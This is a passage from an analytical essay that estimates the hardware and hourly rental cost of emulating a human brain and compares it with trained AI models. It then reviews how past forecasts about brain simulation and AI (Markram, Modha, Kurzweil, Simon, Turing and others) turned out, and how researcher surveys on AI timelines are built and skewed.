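The memo's central estimate is only 20,000 H100s because it assumes that developers can also store some of the plasticity data less precisely, and then delete enough weak synapses to save over 40 percent of the remaining memory. It acknowledges that nobody has validated such deletions in a detailed brain simulation. Even the resulting 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 H100s, 5,000 more than the memo estimates.

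The memo's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that reading speed no longer limits an event-driven simulation. Each update moves about 64 bytes, and because spikes arrive at scattered places in memory, a processor may reach only 10 to 30 percent of its normal reading speed. At one spike per second, reading alone would then take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. At three spikes per second, the memo's more cautious assumption, it would take three times as many.

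Processors also have to exchange spikes. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, an average of 8.6 million fire in every 0.1-millisecond step, and many have targets on other processors. Schons blames the slow speed of the Fudan simulation mainly on GPUs waiting for these messages. According to the memo, an emulation could still run at up to five times human speed, but no simulation of this size has come close.

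The simpler scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons, which need at most 40 operations per millisecond. This cuts the computation for neurons by a factor of over 80, but hardly affects the total if the computer updates every synapse at every step. Schons gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain with the simplest neurons, which corresponds to six operations per synapse update instead of eight.

Event-driven simulation helps the simple model much more. Even at 100 operations per arriving spike, the model needs only about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 300 H100s. But if it stores a four-byte strength and a four-byte address for each synapse, it needs 1.4 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 17,000 H100s. This is close to Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs. Most of the arithmetic circuits would be idle, and the simulated brain could not learn.

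### The price of an hour's work

The memo assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. The price on 28 November 2026 was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices vary a lot between sellers. In mid-October, the transaction price was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

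At $2.95 an hour per H100, simulating the detailed brain with plasticity costs about $160,000 an hour. The other rental prices put it between $150,000 and $250,000. The simple brain costs $50,000 an hour, and the memo's 20,000 processors cost $59,000 instead of $40,000. Newer chips don't lower the cost yet. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory but rents for $10.85 an hour, so each gigabyte costs slightly more than on an H100.

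Suppose a company needs a 2,000-word briefing, about 3,000 tokens, that takes a skilled person three hours to write. In the memo, a senior employee costs $200 an hour and the best trained models cost $10–30 per million output tokens.

| Writer | Cost of the briefing |
|---|---|
| Senior employee | $600 |
| Emulation at human speed | $480,000 |
| Trained model, text only | 3–9 cents |
| Trained model that also writes 30,000 tokens of intermediate steps | up to $1 |

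The emulation costs 800 times as much as the employee. If it ran at five times human speed on the same processors, it would still cost 160 times as much. The trained model's draft may be worse, but even if the company paid the employee to correct it for an hour, the total would be only about $200. Token prices could rise a hundredfold without changing the ranking in the table.

Part of the model's advantage is that a company stores one set of parameters and uses it to answer many customers at once. Copies of an emulated person could share one stored set of synapses in the same way, but only until they learned different things. Each copy would then need its own set.

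### How far could the cost fall?

To become cheaper, emulation most needs faster memory and faster connections between chips, but both are improving slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, processors become 243 times faster over ten years, but memory becomes only about 10 times faster and connections about 5 times.

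Computing prices can also rise. By autumn 2026, the rent of an H100 had risen 35 percent since January, and the rent of the newer H200 had risen 160 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Neuromorphic hardware might cost less, since about 1,300 machines like Intel's Hala Point would hold 170 trillion synapses and use less than a tenth of the power of 55,000 H100s. But Hala Point is a research system without a market price.

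A much larger saving is possible if most of the brain's activity doesn't matter for its work. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, by whatever method. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Fifteen H100s provide that much and together cost $44 an hour. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, 10^15 FLOP/s allows about six operations per spike and none for tracking voltages.

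Other estimates are also far below the detailed scenario. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites Drexler's estimate of less than 10^15 FLOP/s, which he reached by comparing AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks. AI Impacts' own estimate, based on how fast the brain passes signals along its connections, is between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2023), also suggested that emulation may need less computing than people assume if copying the brain's circuits is enough.

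These estimates help the case for emulation less than they seem to, because they count operations and not memory. Storing one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of 2,100 H100s and cost $6,300 an hour. To cut that to $44, developers would have to leave out nearly all of the synapses, and the program would no longer be a copy of a brain.

They would also need another source for the software, and the post *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* identifies training as one. So if Carlsmith is right, his estimate mainly favors machine learning.

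The next table compares these cases at $2.95 per processor.

| What the computer has to do | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse of the detailed model at every step | 9 million | $27 million |
| Run the detailed model with plasticity, updating synapses only when spikes arrive | 55,000 | $160,000 |
| Run the simple model with fixed synapses, updating them only when spikes arrive | 17,000 | $50,000 |
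| Store one byte per synapse | 2,100 | $6,300 |
| Perform 10^15 operations a second | 15 | $44 |

The choice of supplier changes the cost by a factor of 1.6, and the simple model costs about a third as much as the detailed one with plasticity. The cost depends far more on how much of the brain's detail the program has to keep, and it falls by a factor of more than 3,000 between the second row and the last. The cost could also be much higher than in any row. If an emulation had to track the chemicals inside neurons, it would need 10^25 FLOP/s by the 2008 roadmap's estimate, about 700,000 times as much as the detailed scenario. Nobody can give a reliable price until experiments show which details matter, but in these estimates an emulated worker is cheaper than a human one only near the bottom of the table.

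### Compressing the copy

An owner might use the expensive emulation only once, to train a cheaper replacement. Developers already do this with language models through distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

Running the detailed emulation for a year, 16 hours a day, would cost about $930 million. The largest AI companies could easily afford that, but they might learn little from what the emulation said. If it talked the whole time at 150 words a minute, it would produce about 70 million tokens, while Chinchilla was trained on 20,000 times as many. Developers would have far more data if they also trained the small network on the activity of the simulated neurons. Alternatively, they could start from an existing language model and use the emulation only to adjust it.

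According to the memo, a small network could plausibly learn to predict what an emulated person does in the next few seconds. The memo expresses much less confidence about predicting how the person's memories and beliefs would change over months, because developers might have to run the emulation for just as long to find out. A network that reproduced only the person's behaviour would not be an emulation, and forecasters should probably count it as machine learning because its makers would have trained it. It would also have to compete with models built without a brain scan.

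### When only a human brain will do

Price matters less if a customer wants a particular person rather than a piece of work. Some people would pay a great deal for a copy of themselves, and a government might copy a trusted adviser to get more hours of work. The second use is doubtful, according to the memo, because the living adviser costs far less and small errors in the rules for plasticity could change a copy's character, as drugs can change a person's. There could be real demand for copies of oneself, but the buyers would be paying for survival rather than for practical AI.

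Scientists may be better customers, because they can learn from short experiments and don't always need real-time speed. They can also start with smaller brains. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest neurons would take about 20 GPUs, which would cost $59 an hour at the H100 price. A laboratory could run the simulation continuously for a year for about $520,000.

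## How earlier predictions turned out

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to reconstruct a mammal's brain in a supercomputer. In July 2009 he told the TED Global conference that his mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said his team could do it within ten years, according to the transcript of Film Platform's *InSilico* (2024), a documentary about the project. The team had not built such a model by 2019.

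The magazine Orbiter (2019) reported on the day Markram's ten years ran out that he had not succeeded. He had stopped treating conversation as the test long before. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he looked forward to a conscious machine that would talk back to him and search the internet by itself, "like a Pinocchio". But by 2013, in National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, he was complaining that people expected his model to speak or do something interesting. He admitted that his TED talk was partly to blame, and said he was trying to organise data.

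His deadline was already unrealistic by then. The 2013 simulation had 100 blocks of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons each, or a million neurons in all. A human brain has 86,000 times as many. To reach that size by 2019, the model would have had to double every four to five months. The detailed reconstruction his team published in 2015 had only about 31,000 neurons.

Erin McKiernan, who builds models of single neurons, told National Geographic that she liked Markram's approach but did not believe his predicted date. She said nobody knew which ion channels many neurons contain or how those channels work together, and people knew even less about how neurons connect. She was right to doubt the date, and the missing measurements she pointed to are still the main obstacle.

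### A simulation the size of a cat's cortex

Four months after Markram's talk, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, gives its size as 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. It ran on 147,456 processors, at best 83 times slower than real time. It won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing.

In an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, Markram called Modha's cat-scale simulation a hoax and a scam. According to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he objected that Modha had used "point neurons", which have no branches or detailed ion channels. Modha had not claimed his program could do what a cat does. He wrote that his rat-scale simulation doesn't sniff cheese and his cat-scale simulation doesn't chase the rat, and he kept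 telling journalists that "cat-scale" did not mean a cat brain. The correction didn't spread very far, and Sejnowski's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010) still described the announcement as a program that simulated a cat brain.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski thought the activity in both men's models looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behaviour, because neither model had senses or muscles. Sebastian Seung, another neuroscientist, turned Markram's accusation against him in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He argued that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and asked how outsiders could know that Markram wasn't doing the same. Blue Brain had realistic neurons, but it connected them largely at random and had no clear criterion for success.

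Later work on flies suggests that the detail of simulated neurons, which Markram and Modha argued about, matters less than a measured wiring diagram, which neither man had. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum gave a fruit fly reacting to sugar water as an example of something nobody could simulate. In 2024 Shiu's team predicted part of that reaction using a measured wiring diagram and neurons at least as simple as the ones Markram had ridiculed. A cat may need more detailed neurons than a fly, so this doesn't prove that Modha's neurons would have been good enough.

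Modha also made a forecast, that a human-scale simulation might run in nearly real time by 2019. His model covered 4.5 percent of the human cortex and ran 83 times too slowly on a machine that performed 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A full-sized model in real time would therefore need

0.5 × 10^15 × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 9.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Modha rounded the required speed up to 10^18 operations per second and extended the trend of the fastest supercomputers to predict when one would reach it. Frontier, the first to do so in the public rankings, arrived in 2022, so his hardware forecast was only three years out. In November 2012, IBM presented a simulated network the size of a human brain, with 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but it ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. Fudan University's model still ran 120 times slower than real time in 2024. Modha never said that the simulation would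 think.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's next venture, the Human Brain Project, as one of two research "flagships", each with about €1 billion over ten years. The goal in the original proposal, quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), was to build a computing infrastructure for brain researchers around the world "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Roughly speaking, the project built the infrastructure but got nowhere near the emulation.

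The project ran into trouble almost at once. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a report from Nature, reports that Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut a large part of the project's cognitive neuroscience in 2014, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which several hundred eventually signed. They wrote that the project was badly run and had partly lost its scientific direction, and asked the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose before the next round of funding. Markram's explanation was that some neuroscientists weren't ready to unite behind a single vision.

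A 27-member mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. It told the project to choose a few concrete objectives it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, and describe its mission accurately to the public. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body, which ended Markram's control.

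Under its new leaders, the project launched six platforms in 2016 for brain simulation, robotics and other purposes. They had little to do with one another at first, but in its last three years the project joined them into EBRAINS, a collection of data, models and software that any brain researcher can use. When the project ended in September 2023, it had spent €607 million, well short of the promised billion. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding, but according to a more precise breakdown in Scientific American, €406 million came from the EU.

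Pipa and four other experts wrote a very favourable assessment for the Commission. They credit the project with more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and one of the most complete atlases of the human brain. EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users by the end. The project exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets, especially those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. Such counts are a sensible way to judge an infrastructure, but they can't show whether a simulation works like a brain. Pipa and colleagues are more reserved on that question, describing the work of connecting the brain's smallest parts to behaviour as still in an early phase.

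Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, finds that the project's leaders first promised a full digital brain, then moved towards databases that researchers can search at any scale, from a synapse to a whole region. Part of this shift came during the competition for funding, when Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier strengthened the computing side of the proposal to suit an information technology programme. Frégnac believes this lost them the trust of neuroscientists, who saw the most interesting part of the project disappear.

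Yves Frégnac was a member of the project and had criticised it in *Nature* in 2014, so he is no more neutral than the Commission. But his best evidence comes from Markram, who told *Science* in 2011 that his team was building a facility for making brain models and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. Scientists would book half a day on it to test a hypothesis, as they do on a telescope. That describes EBRAINS fairly well, so this forecast has mostly come true. The more exciting forecast Markram made in 2009, which over 1.5 million people have watched, failed.

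Frégnac also predicted that a project of this size was "doomed to succeed", because after a certain point neither the scientists nor the funders can risk calling it a failure. He contrasted this with the Moon landings, where success was clearly defined and included bringing the astronauts home. He expected the project to be judged in the end on its new technology, its infrastructure, and the communities that had learned to work together, and no longer on its original promise. Three years later, Pipa and colleagues praised all three and did not assess the promised emulation.

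The two accounts hardly differ on what the project produced, so a reader can accept both. The original forecast about brain simulation failed, but the project did much better at producing tools, some of which may help patients without reproducing anyone's thoughts. One clinical trial, with 356 people in 11 French hospitals, tests whether a model fitted to a patient's brain scans helps surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. It remains unclear whether these results required a flagship project, and Frégnac notes that nobody has shown why several smaller projects couldn't have achieved as much.

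### Blue Brain's accomplished mission

Blue Brain continued separately with money from the Swiss government. Frégnac reported in 2021 that the project's official end date had moved to 2050, but it closed at the end of 2024 and declared its mission accomplished.

The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the project as a success because it had overcome most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains, and of parts of rat and human brains. Its models represent the average mouse and are "not exact digital twins" of any particular brain. They are detailed for most regions and simplified for the ones that scientists know less about. Software works out the connections between neurons.

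In its closing statement, the Blue Brain Project claims to have all the main algorithms for "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". It lists nine achievements, such as growing artificial neurons in realistic shapes and simulating the whole mouse brain on supercomputers. All nine concern building and running models, not whether a model behaves like a mouse, so Seung's complaint about the missing criterion still applies. The project did settle on a definition of success, but it doesn't cover the human brain that Markram had promised.

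Blue Brain's by-products include about 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 18 million lines of published code. Since 2025, a non-profit foundation has offered the project's models to other scientists as virtual laboratories. If researchers map the wiring of a mouse brain, they could use it to replace the models' estimated wiring and keep much of the software.

### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He gave the same year when O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain. He also told Computerwoche that very accurate simulations of all the brain's regions would exist by the late 2020s, which he called "a conservative expectation".

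Kurzweil based his forecast about brain simulation on the claims that the amount of data about the brain doubled every year and that 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to emulate it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2011, but fifteen years later nobody has an accurate simulation of even one region of the human brain. More data helps only if it includes the quantities a model needs, such as synapse strengths. Kurzweil's forecast will almost certainly fail, since even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is about twenty years later.

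His forecast about AI has held up much better, though nobody can check it for another three years. If it comes true, he will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the method, because he expected reverse-engineering of the brain to supply much of the software.

In 2010, Kurzweil judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009, or 86 percent, to be entirely or essentially correct. Some independent estimates of his accuracy are much lower. Many of his predictions are hard to score because they combine several claims. In a 1999 book, for example, he wrote that by 2019 most of the world's computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution. Neural networks now use an enormous amount of computing, several years later than he predicted, but genetic algorithms never became nearly as important.

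### Ten years to a chess champion

AI's founders were also bad at setting dates. Frégnac compares Markram's ten-year prediction with a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked for money to bring ten researchers together for a summer. The comparison is a little unfair to the four, because they promised a significant advance on one or more problems that summer, not a machine with human intelligence.

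In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In a 1965 book, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

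The chess forecast is the most useful because it had a deadline and a clear test. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years late. A leading chess program of 1958 looked at about six positions a second, whereas Deep Blue could look at 200 million. Simon and Newell had expected programs to win without such speed, by imitating the selective way people choose moves, and they were mostly wrong about that. The theorem forecast turned out similarly. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, by searching through a huge number of logical steps.

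Simon's and Minsky's general forecasts went wrong for a different reason. Early programs did well on problems with a few exact rules, and both men assumed that other kinds of thinking would be similar. But a program needs an enormous amount of everyday knowledge to understand a newspaper, and nobody knew how to write it all down.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's government tried to solve that problem with faster machines. Its Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than $400 million. The planners wanted computers that reason from stored facts and rules. Given "every bus has brakes" and "number 12 is a bus", such a computer concludes that number 12 has brakes, which counts as one logical inference. The plan called for 100 million to a billion inferences a second, and for machines that could translate between languages and talk with their users.

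The engineers built parallel machines that came close to the lower speed target. But ordinary processors were improving so quickly that few customers wanted special ones, and the machines could not hold a conversation. In 1992 the ministry in charge offered the software free to anyone, and its next computing programme gave more attention to neural networks.

The planners, like Modha, had forecast a computing speed fairly well, but they had also assumed, as he had not, that intelligence would follow from it. A machine that draws a hundred million conclusions a second still needs people to supply correct rules, and writing those rules was the slow and expensive part, as it was for Project Halo.

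### Forecasters who backed learning

Some early forecasters did choose the approach that later won. Alan Turing predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that in about fifty years an average questioner, after five minutes of typed conversation with a computer and a person, would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling which was which. He thought the program would need about a billion binary digits. Since he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, he worked out that sixty people would need fifty years:

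60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion

Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments.

Computers missed Turing's deadline, but they have since passed his test. In five-minute trials reported by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025, questioners took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it had been told to play a particular character. Turing was also right that writing everything by hand would take too long, which was his main reason for backing learning. But he underestimated the teaching and storage required. He guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, whereas Chinchilla trained on thousands of times more language than a child hears. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla also needs about a thousand times the storage he allowed.

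The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt made bolder claims for the perceptron, an early trainable network. In July 1958 the New York Times reported on a demonstration in which a computer learned, after fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The article also carried a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. Trained networks now do all of this. People who admire Rosenblatt's foresight tend not to mention that the same article reported the US Navy's hope for a machine that could walk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

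Rosenblatt was right that a network could learn to perceive from examples. But his training method could adjust only one layer of connections, so a bigger perceptron would not have been enough. The later successes of neural networks needed backpropagation, far more examples and far more powerful computers than he had.

Supporters of deep learning have also predicted results too soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Programs can match specialists at finding particular signs of disease in an image, but a radiologist also combines scans with a patient's history and advises other doctors.

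### Doubts that later results overtook

Minsky became the best-known critic of Rosenblatt's approach. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks of certain kinds can't compute some simple functions. The standard example is "A or B, but not both". Suppose a neuron fires when w₁A + w₂B is greater than a threshold θ, where A and B are each 0 or 1. It then has to meet four conditions:

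- With neither input, it stays silent, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With A alone, it fires, so w₁ > θ.
- With B alone, it fires, so w₂ > θ.
- With both, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, because θ is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

An extra layer solves the problem. One neuron can compute "A and not B", another "B and not A", and a third can fire if either of them does. McCulloch and Pitts could already have wired such a net by hand in 1943. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the neurons in the middle, and Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be sterile. Their theorems still hold, but this judgement proved wrong in the 1980s, when researchers showed that backpropagation could train such networks.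 In the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. This doubt was reasonable at the time, but AlexNet showed in 2012 that such networks could succeed on a large problem too.

LeCun said in a podcast interview in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write such things down. He meant the example to show what text could not teach, but it was a bad one, since language models were answering questions about it correctly within about a year. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove a grasp of physics, and his broader argument for learning from video may still be right.

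In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Models have since improved enormously on tests, but they still invent facts, which was one of his complaints. Both his supporters and his critics can claim to have been right because there is no agreed way to measure whether deep learning has hit a wall.

One forecast from the brain-simulation field has held up well so far. Eugene Izhikevich, who had helped build a model with 100 billion neurons, told National Geographic in 2013 that other technologies would do everything the brain does, faster and better, before any simulation could, and that by then "the problem won't be interesting anymore". His reason was that computers already beat people at arithmetic and chess. Machines have also learned to write essays and recognise faces, but the arithmetic and chess programs were weak evidence that they would,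 because those programs depended on hand-written rules and search.

### The predictions people remember

| Forecast | Deadline | What would have counted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | Questioners right at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes | Missed; achieved by 2025 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | A computer is world chess champion | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
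| Simon, 1965 | 1985 | Machines can do any work a man can do | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | AI "substantially solved" | Missed |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | None | Many-layered perceptrons lead nowhere | Wrong |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | 1992 | Very fast inference, translation and conversation | Speed roughly reached, the rest missed |
| Markram, 2009 | 2019 | A detailed model of a human brain | Missed |
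| Modha, 2009 | 2019 | Computers able to run a human-scale simulation in nearly real time | Computing speed reached in 2022, no such simulation by 2024 |
| Human Brain Project, 2013 | 2023 for the infrastructure, none for emulation | Shared infrastructure and, "ultimately", emulation | Infrastructure built, no emulation |
| Kurzweil, on simulation | Late 2020s | Accurate simulations of all brain regions | Open, but almost certain to fail |
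| Kurzweil, on AI | 2029 | AI can do everything a human can | Open |
| Izhikevich, 2013 | None | Other technologies overtake the brain before simulation does | Right so far |
| Hinton, 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | Matched on some tasks, not the whole job |
| LeCun, 2022 | None | Models trained on text never learn that objects move with a table | Wrong by about 2023 |

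Most of the deadlines passed without success, but we can't infer from this how often forecasters are wrong. We remember these predictions because they were famous, expensive or embarrassing, or because they later looked brilliant. McKiernan's doubt about Markram's date was more accurate than Markram's promise, but hardly anyone quotes it. Adding Hanson's slow timeline for AI or Drexler's partly correct forecast of specialised services would not make the list more representative.

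Selective reporting can also make lucky guesses look like skill. If a thousand people each pick a year between 2001 and 2050 at random for some breakthrough, about twenty will name the right year. If journalists then interview only those twenty, readers will see people with perfect records, even though none of them had any skill. One person can produce the same effect by making many predictions and reminding people only of the successes.

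People also misremember how predictions were worded. Modha's "cat-scale" simulation is often described as a simulated cat brain, and the Dartmouth proposal, which requested funding for a summer's research, as a promise to simulate human intelligence. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Writers still cite the quotation as proof of the field's arrogance, although Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. A fairer test would include every forecast in a defined group, in its original wording, as the better statistical studies try to do.

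## How forecasts of AI research are made and judged

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to judge AI forecasts as a group instead of picking out famous ones. They used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s, which two researchers had gathered through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each date into a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance.

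Armstrong and Kaj Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34 percent of the expert predictions and 39 percent of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that expertise added nothing. One popular explanation is that a forecast of about twenty years makes a researcher's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's current career.

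Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, only one for how the forecaster reached the prediction. Exactly 62 entries in that column read "expert authority", which seems to mean that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they misread the column. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others had been counted as both experts and non-experts.

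Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Forecasters | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who work directly on general intelligence are about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. This difference doesn't show which group is right, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

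Collections of published predictions also lean towards early dates, even when the predictions are labelled correctly. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two likely reasons: optimists are more likely to become experts in a field, and publishers prefer optimistic predictions. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, whose most common answer was that adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. The database seems to count this poll as a single prediction, just as it would count a guess by one enthusiast.

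The same selection effect applies to forecasts about particular approaches. A neuroscientist who thinks brain emulation is hopeless is unlikely to join an emulation project, so Schons probably heard earlier dates from the more than 50 researchers he spoke with than he would have heard from a random sample of neuroscientists.

### Asking researchers which approach will work

Surveys can reduce this problem by asking everyone in a defined group the same question. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom emailed 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31 percent) replied.

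| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

Müller and Bostrom defined the target as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to it and let them choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9 percent of respondents. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience had 42 percent, artificial neural networks 39.6 percent, and whole brain emulation 29 percent.

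These answers were a mediocre forecast. Today's language models combine neural networks, faster hardware and large data sets. The questionnaire listed these as three separate options, and each was less popular than cognitive science. AlexNet had appeared only weeks before the first questionnaires went out, so most respondents had little reason to expect what followed. More respondents chose algorithms from neuroscience than neural networks, but recent brain research has so far contributed little to general-purpose models.

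The 29 percent for emulation depends heavily on who answered. About 33 of its 49 votes came from participants in the conferences on general intelligence, 46 percent of whom chose it. None of the most cited authors chose it, but only 29 of them replied. If one in ten of these authors favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would include no supporters about 5 percent of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). The result rules out broad support among them, but not a small minority of supporters.

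Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics would not reply to their survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, but got only three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

One respondent, quoted in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, wrote that people could reach human-level AI by reverse engineering the brain or by invention, and that researchers should try both because nobody knew which would succeed. Someone with that view could select several approaches without predicting which would succeed. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant connection between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

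For its 2025 report, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, a question closer to today's dispute. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This is evidence only against the forecast that bigger language models will be enough. People sometimes cite it as a vote against machine learning, but LeCun or a researcher who thinks that today's models need one more good idea could give the same answer.

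### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has run the longest series of large surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of participants as 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the results of a 2023 survey that included two similar questions. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The second date is 69 years after the first, but it should not be later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation.

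AI Impacts says that questions about tasks and questions about occupations have always had very different answers. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the question was when occupations could be automated, whether or not employers did so. Perhaps "task" makes people think of a test, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a priest.

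A larger sample doesn't solve this. With 2,778 respondents, the sampling error on a percentage is only about one point, but everyone still reads the same wording. According to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even with a single definition. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which something has a 50 percent chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens within 20 years.

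Changes between surveys should be more informative than the forecast dates themselves, because the questions stay nearly identical. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast for outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but AI Impacts also invited authors from six conferences and journals in 2023, up from two in 2022, so some of the shift may come from asking different people.

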